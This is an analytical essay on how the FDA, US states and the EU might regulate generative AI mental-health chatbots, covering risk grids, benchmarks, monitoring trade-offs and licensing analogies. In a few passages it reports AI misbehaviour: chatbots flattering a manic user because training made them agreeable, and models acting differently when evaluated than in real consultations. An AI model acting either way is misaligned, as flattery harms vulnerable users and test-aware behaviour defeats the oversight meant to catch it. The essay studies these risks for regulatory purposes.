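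Advice to use hydrocortisone on poison ivy ranks as low risk, while advice on whether chest pain needs a trip to the emergency department ranks as high risk, even though it is only information. Prescribing antibiotics for a confirmed throat infection without a doctor ranks as less risky than starting stroke treatment without one.

*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) compares this to the usual way of assessing medical device risk, which combines the probability of harm with its severity. The more independently software acts, the fewer chances anyone has to catch a mistake. Opacity is not one of the factors, so an interpretable model and a black box that did the same job would get the same risk score, and the FDA would expect similar evidence for both.

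A mental health chatbot is hard to place on the grid because its position can change within a single conversation. The placements below are illustrative and do not come from the FDA.

| What the chatbot does | Independence | Consequence of an error |
|---|---|---|
| Explains that poor sleep is common in depression | Neutral information | Limited |
| Suggests, from what a user has written, that they take the week off work | Directs action | Moderate |
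| Tells a user who has mentioned pills that calling someone can wait until Monday | Directs action | Severe |
| Delivers a course of therapy with no clinician involved | Arguably acts alone | Severe |

A company could not lower its score by choosing softer words. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) notes that an output may become more directive as it becomes more specific or personal, even if it avoids words such as "should". According to Innolitics, adding "talk to your doctor" would not lower the score either. The FDA would also assess how realistic conversations unfold, since a chat that begins with information can drift into telling someone what to do. The agency might rank products for patients as riskier than those for clinicians because patients can't check the output.

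The last row of the table shows a weakness in the first axis. Prescribing a drug is clearly an action and explaining one is clearly information, but in therapy the conversation is itself the treatment. A company could describe its chatbot as offering only information while the user is in effect receiving unsupervised care. The second axis is harder to dispute. If the FDA scores a product by the worst conversation it can realistically expect, nearly every chatbot for depression belongs near the severe end.

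### From benchmarks to a prospective study

The FDA proposes to assess generative AI devices somewhat as medicine assesses doctors, whom examiners can't test on every possible patient. The agency's reason, quoted in Eglovitch (2026), *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*, is that the range of possible inputs and outputs may be too large for conventional testing to be practical.

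The FDA's paper cites two studies that it says found generative AI "too broad, adaptive, and opaque" for the current rules on devices. Those researchers recommend exams, supervised practice and periodic re-evaluation, not explanations of the model. The FDA also lists limited visibility into models from other companies as a risk. To address this, it suggests a voluntary, confidential file in which a developer could describe the model's architecture, training data sources, known failures in healthcare and planned updates. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reports that submitting a file would not authorise the model for any medical use. Someone could read the whole file and still be unable to predict what the model would say to a person in crisis.

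The proposed assessment has two stages. The first is benchmarking, which means running large numbers of test cases on the finished product, not on the underlying model alone. Innolitics lists ten elements, several of which overlap with the research on vulnerable users. Testers would measure how long a device takes to escalate when someone's condition gets worse, and whether it reassures people too much. They would try to make it abandon its role through emotional manipulation or over many turns. They would repeat questions in different words and check the results for people with different dialects and levels of literacy. Refusing too often or sending everyone to the emergency department would count as a failure. All ten elements concern how the device behaves, and none requires the company to explain how the device produces its answers.

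The FDA wants people independent of both the device maker and the model's developer to judge the answers, and it would also accept a similarly independent language model as a judge. Redwood Research's work on chain-of-thought faithfulness gives some reason for caution about using one, since changing the judge model considerably changed the results for the same transcripts.

The second stage is clinical confirmation, for which the FDA describes five approaches of increasing rigour:

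1. running the device on records of real patients' messages
2. shadow deployment, in which the device answers live messages but nobody acts on its answers
3. conversations with actors trained to play patients
4. review of real cases by clinicians
5. a prospective study, possibly a randomised trial

Not every device would have to reach the last step. For a chatbot used in a crisis, the first two steps leave out how the user reacts to the reply, as does replaying fixed messages to a model with activation capping. Actors do react, but they can't get better or worse as a real user could. Clinicians can judge whether a reply was good, but their judgment doesn't show whether it helped the user. So if a product claims to treat depression, only a prospective study measures whether it does.

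Where there is no single right answer, the FDA suggests comparing a device with the consensus of a panel of clinicians or with "a median clinician in practice". Lenz objects that the paper doesn't discuss how a company should specify its device's purpose, which any pass mark depends on. The objection seems especially relevant to emotional support, where even therapists disagree about when to comfort someone and when to challenge them.

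### Less certainty before release, more monitoring after

The paper's most important question is whether the FDA should accept more uncertainty before release if a company monitors its device more closely afterwards. The company might repeat the benchmarks periodically, have independent clinicians read a sample of real conversations, and watch for declining performance.

Innolitics has lobbied for this trade since 2024 and says it is better for both industry and regulators. It argues that a study before release tests one version on one group of people, while monitoring can catch failures that nobody predicted. It also admits that the trade would let companies delay some costs until they have revenue. That is a commercial advantage, but it could also let a small company with a good product survive long enough to sell it.

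In 2019 the FDA issued guidance on when it could accept more uncertainty before approval if controls afterwards balanced it. Lenz writes that in practice the agency has been reluctant to accept more uncertainty on those terms.

The value of the trade depends on the size of the harm. Suppose a company stops testing after 300 conversations without a serious failure, instead of running 3,000. By the rule of three, it can rule out only failure rates above 1 in 100, not 1 in 1,000, so its first 30,000 real conversations might contain 300 serious failures instead of 30. If clinicians read a random 600 (2%) of those conversations, they would expect to see about six of the 300 failures and could quickly withdraw the device. But if the true rate were 1 in 1,000, they would have only a 45% chance of seeing any ($1 - 0.999^{600} \approx 0.45$).

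Monitoring is therefore a reasonable substitute for testing when failures are common and easy to fix, but a poor one when they are rare and irreversible, as deaths by suicide are. The FDA's second axis could settle much of the question by allowing the substitution when consequences are limited and mostly ruling it out when they are severe. Covington points out that the paper does not specify how much evidence each part of the grid would require.

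### The advisory committee on mental health

Nine months before the paper came out, on 6 November 2025, the FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee of outside experts met to discuss a hypothetical prescription chatbot for adults with major depression who were not in therapy. According to FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025), members wanted trials that excluded few people, compared the device with something better than a waiting list, and measured how people were coping in their lives as well as their answers to a symptom questionnaire. They also wanted to know how often the device would miss a safety problem, and they favoured having clinicians monitor its use at first.

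The FDA then made the scenario riskier. If people with a diagnosis could buy the chatbot without a prescription, members would consider it only for mild depression. If it diagnosed and treated people on its own, they would want extensive randomised trials, and they thought current systems could not reliably do this. For anyone aged 21 or under, they wanted a device designed for each age group and large, well-controlled trials run by specialists. They were very uncomfortable with any use in this group without a clinician involved.

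Members of the public also spoke. Diana Zuckerman, who heads the National Center for Health Research, wanted the FDA to require randomised trials. Michael Abrams of the consumer group Public Citizen said that children should not use autonomous therapy tools until trials had shown them to be safe and effective in adults.

Several speakers worried about testing a product that keeps changing. Zuckerman called it nearly impossible, particularly for an understaffed agency. Abrams wanted companies to analyse drift before release, and warned that a company could use FDA authorisation to defend itself against compensation claims from people it had harmed. Nicholas Jacobson, who led the Therabot trial, thought developers would have to do the continuous testing themselves while the FDA audited their methods. Two MIT researchers proposed giving independent researchers direct access so that they could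 run their own simulated crises. Such access would make Jacobson's approach easier to trust, because an auditor who sees only the company's procedures may never learn that its tests are too easy.

The FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) records that several members thought it would be useful for the label to name the underlying model. Members also wanted the label to describe how the company had shown that the device works. Neither summary mentions a committee member asking a company to explain its model's internal workings. Patricia Areán, a former division director at the National Institute of Mental Health, came closest when she said developers should build therapy chatbots around a well-tested mechanism. She meant a mechanism of therapy, such as helping people question hopeless thoughts, which concerns patients rather than the model.

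Slingshot AI, which makes Ash, argued against new rules. Its psychologist told the committee that a well-designed wellness product carries little risk, that existing FDA policy already addresses the main dangers, and that Ash repeatedly tells users it can't diagnose them. The argument has some merit, because people under stress may benefit from a product that would never reach them if it needed a two-year trial, and the FDA already chooses not to enforce its rules for many low-risk tools.

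Zuckerman answered that wellness and mental health care overlap, and that a vulnerable user may move quickly from a mild problem to a crisis. Slingshot's later audit supports this, because about 1% of a random sample of conversations showed signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Even if Ash handled all of them well, a product used in such conversations every day is low-risk only because of its safeguards, so somebody has to check that they work.

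### What the FDA has authorised

At that meeting, Michelle Tarver, who runs the FDA's device centre, said the agency had authorised more than 1,200 AI devices, but none that used generative AI for mental health. After the discussion paper appeared, a government spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the total had passed 1,500 and that the agency had not yet authorised any generative AI device.

Innolitics gives a different impression. It reports that in December 2025 the FDA cleared a product from UpDoc that uses a language model under a clinician's supervision, but it also describes the product as a conversational interface to a fixed protocol. The two accounts are compatible if the government doesn't count devices whose medical decisions come from fixed rules. Neither account describes an authorised generative AI product for mental health, so they don't conflict there.

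Some companies are nevertheless reaching patients under an FDA pilot called TEMPO, which lets them release products without prior authorisation while they collect data from real use. One of the first participants, Limbic, provides cognitive behavioural therapy through phone calls with an AI voice agent. Acceptance into the pilot does not mean that the FDA has found a product safe or effective. In effect, the FDA is already testing this trade, which its discussion paper only raises as a question. If it publishes the results, they should be more informative than further argument about the principle.

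### The chatbots the FDA doesn't cover

General-purpose chatbots fall outside these requirements because the FDA considers what a product's maker intends it for, and the makers of ChatGPT and similar products don't offer them as treatments. The advisory committee's chair said at the start of the meeting that it would not focus on them. Yet William Agnew of Carnegie Mellon University told the committee that many people use these chatbots for mental health support, and MedTech Dive cites a survey in which nearly a quarter of users said they had done so.

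FDA rules give companies an incentive not to claim that their chatbots treat illness. A company that says its chatbot treats depression, and runs trials to prove it, takes on requirements it could avoid by serving the same people without making that claim. One lawyer told MedTech Dive that most generative AI tools on the market are "dancing around the FDA-regulated space".

To close the gap, Generation Patient, an advocacy nonprofit for young adults with chronic conditions, has asked the FDA to regulate AI companions as medical devices. Its policy director wants more oversight of chatbots regardless of how companies market them. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, welcomed the paper's emphasis on monitoring but sees commercial chatbots as one of the more dangerous uses of generative AI in health. Business groups want narrower oversight. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's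 *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports the two axes but asks the FDA to leave out software that doesn't meet the legal definition of a device. Both positions are among the comments on the paper, which RAPS's *GenAI*, a report by a society of regulatory professionals, puts at more than 500.

US states have moved faster. Three of their laws take quite different approaches.

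| Law | In force since | What it covers | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois, Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act | August 2025 | Anyone offering therapy to the public | Only licensed professionals may provide therapy, and they may not let AI hold therapeutic conversations with clients. Fines reach $10,000 per violation. |
| New York, AI companion law | November 2025 | Software that remembers users, asks about their feelings unprompted and sustains personal conversations | Companies must try to detect suicidal thoughts and refer users to crisis services. They must also remind users, at least every three hours, that they are not talking to a person. |
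| California, SB 243 | January 2026 | Chatbots that can meet social needs and sustain a relationship | Companies must have and publish a protocol for suicidal users. Known minors get a reminder every three hours to take a break. Annual reports begin in July 2027. |

The New York and California definitions depend on what the software can do, so they may cover general-purpose chatbots that the FDA would not regulate. Illinois instead regulates what companies offer. The Associated Press reported in 2025 that people in Illinois who downloaded Ash saw a message from its maker, Slingshot, complaining that the state had banned apps like it while leaving general chatbots alone. The complaint serves Slingshot's interests, but it is reasonable, because a ban on offering therapy removes products that clinicians helped design while people can still describe the same problems to a chatbot that isn't marketed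 as therapy.

None of the three laws requires a company to show that its chatbot is safe or helpful before release. California's reports will show how often a chatbot referred someone to a crisis service. Referrals are easy to count, but if OpenAI's account of the Raine case is right, even repeated referrals may not be enough. Tom Maddox, who took part in the FDA committee's discussion, argued that reminders can't overcome automation bias by themselves and that regulators may need to limit what such systems are allowed to do.

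Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, if this distorts their behaviour in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The ban covers a system's effects as well as its purpose, so a company can violate it without intending harm. In its guidelines on the ban, the European Commission gives the example of a therapeutic chatbot that pushes people with mental disabilities to buy expensive medical products.

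That example involves a clear attempt to take advantage of someone. It is much less certain that a chatbot "exploits" a manic user when it praises his business plan because training has made it agreeable. The ban also defines vulnerability by category, as the older approach in research ethics does. It would cover a fifteen-year-old, but probably not a bereaved adult alone at two in the morning.

The Act's other duties are closer to what people usually mean by transparency. Since August 2026, providers have had to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. The Act also gives people a right to an explanation when an organisation uses certain high-risk systems to make a decision that seriously affects them, such as refusing a loan. The explanation covers the system's role in the decision and the main reasons for it, not the model's internal workings. Legislators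 have postponed until December 2027 the rules this right depends on, and an ordinary chatbot conversation would rarely involve such a decision.

Since August 2025, the Act has also required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them and test them against deliberate attacks. This is the closest the Act comes to requiring proof of performance from a general chatbot, but the requirement targets large-scale risks and doesn't set a standard for how a model should treat an individual in distress.

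### Is a licence the right model for software?

At the November meeting, Areán had suggested clinician credentialing as a model for chatbots, so the idea did not come only from the FDA. The approach has a lot in its favour. A licensing exam tests only a sample of what a candidate can do, and the profession relies on supervision and complaints to catch what the exam missed.

But exam results are better evidence of a person's ability than of a language model's. A psychiatrist who can work through a difficult case will almost certainly notice when a question makes no sense. Anthony Becker, a military psychiatrist, told the committee that models outperform doctors on licensing exams but answer impossible questions with high confidence, failing to recognise that they are impossible. A model may also behave differently in an exam than in a consultation. None of the FDA's ten elements checks for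 this evaluation awareness, although shadow deployment would help because the messages come from real patients. Here, regulators could ask for evidence from inside a model without requiring full mechanistic understanding.

Errors also spread differently when one chatbot serves the clients of many therapists. Suppose that one in 20 of the therapists and chatbots that pass an exam still has a dangerous blind spot, such as missing suicidal intent in people who never mention death. If 10,000 therapists pass and each sees 50 clients, about 500 therapists have the blind spot, and they see about 25,000 of the 500,000 clients. If a single chatbot passes and serves all 500,000, there is a 95% chance that it exposes none of them to the blind spot and a 5% chance that it exposes them all.

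The average is 25,000 in both cases, so licensing one chatbot is no worse in expectation than licensing 10,000 therapists, but the worst case is 20 times as bad. A client whose therapist misses something can also try another therapist, whereas a user who opens a new chat gets the same model. Ruttenberg (2026), in *The FDA Is Asking the Public How to Regulate AI Medical Devices*, objects that the discussion paper never mentions neurodivergent users. A chatbot could match the median clinician on average and still fail most users in one such group wherever it is used.

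Scale also has advantages. A company can test its chatbot on thousands of cases, far more than any human candidate could sit, so regulators can set a much higher pass mark. One correction reaches every user, while a medical board would have to find and retrain 500 therapists. Regulators can also spot a pattern much sooner in reports about a single model than in complaints spread across thousands of practices.

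A licence also works because its holder can lose it. At the November meeting, Dr Clarkson asked whether the developer, the clinicians using the chatbot or the patients would be responsible if it did harm. Jacobson thought it should mainly be the developer. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that groups representing healthcare providers have since urged the FDA to take the same view. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* describes lawyers' concerns about the FDA's authority over devices that can do a doctor's job.

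Licensing is a fair model for judging open-ended work without knowing how the person or program doing it works internally. It is a poor guide to how much evidence to require, because no single decision by a medical board covers half a million consultations. New doctors gain independence gradually, and regulators could similarly require a staged release for each new version of a chatbot. Under the FDA's current approach, though, only companies that present their chatbots as medical would have to apply.
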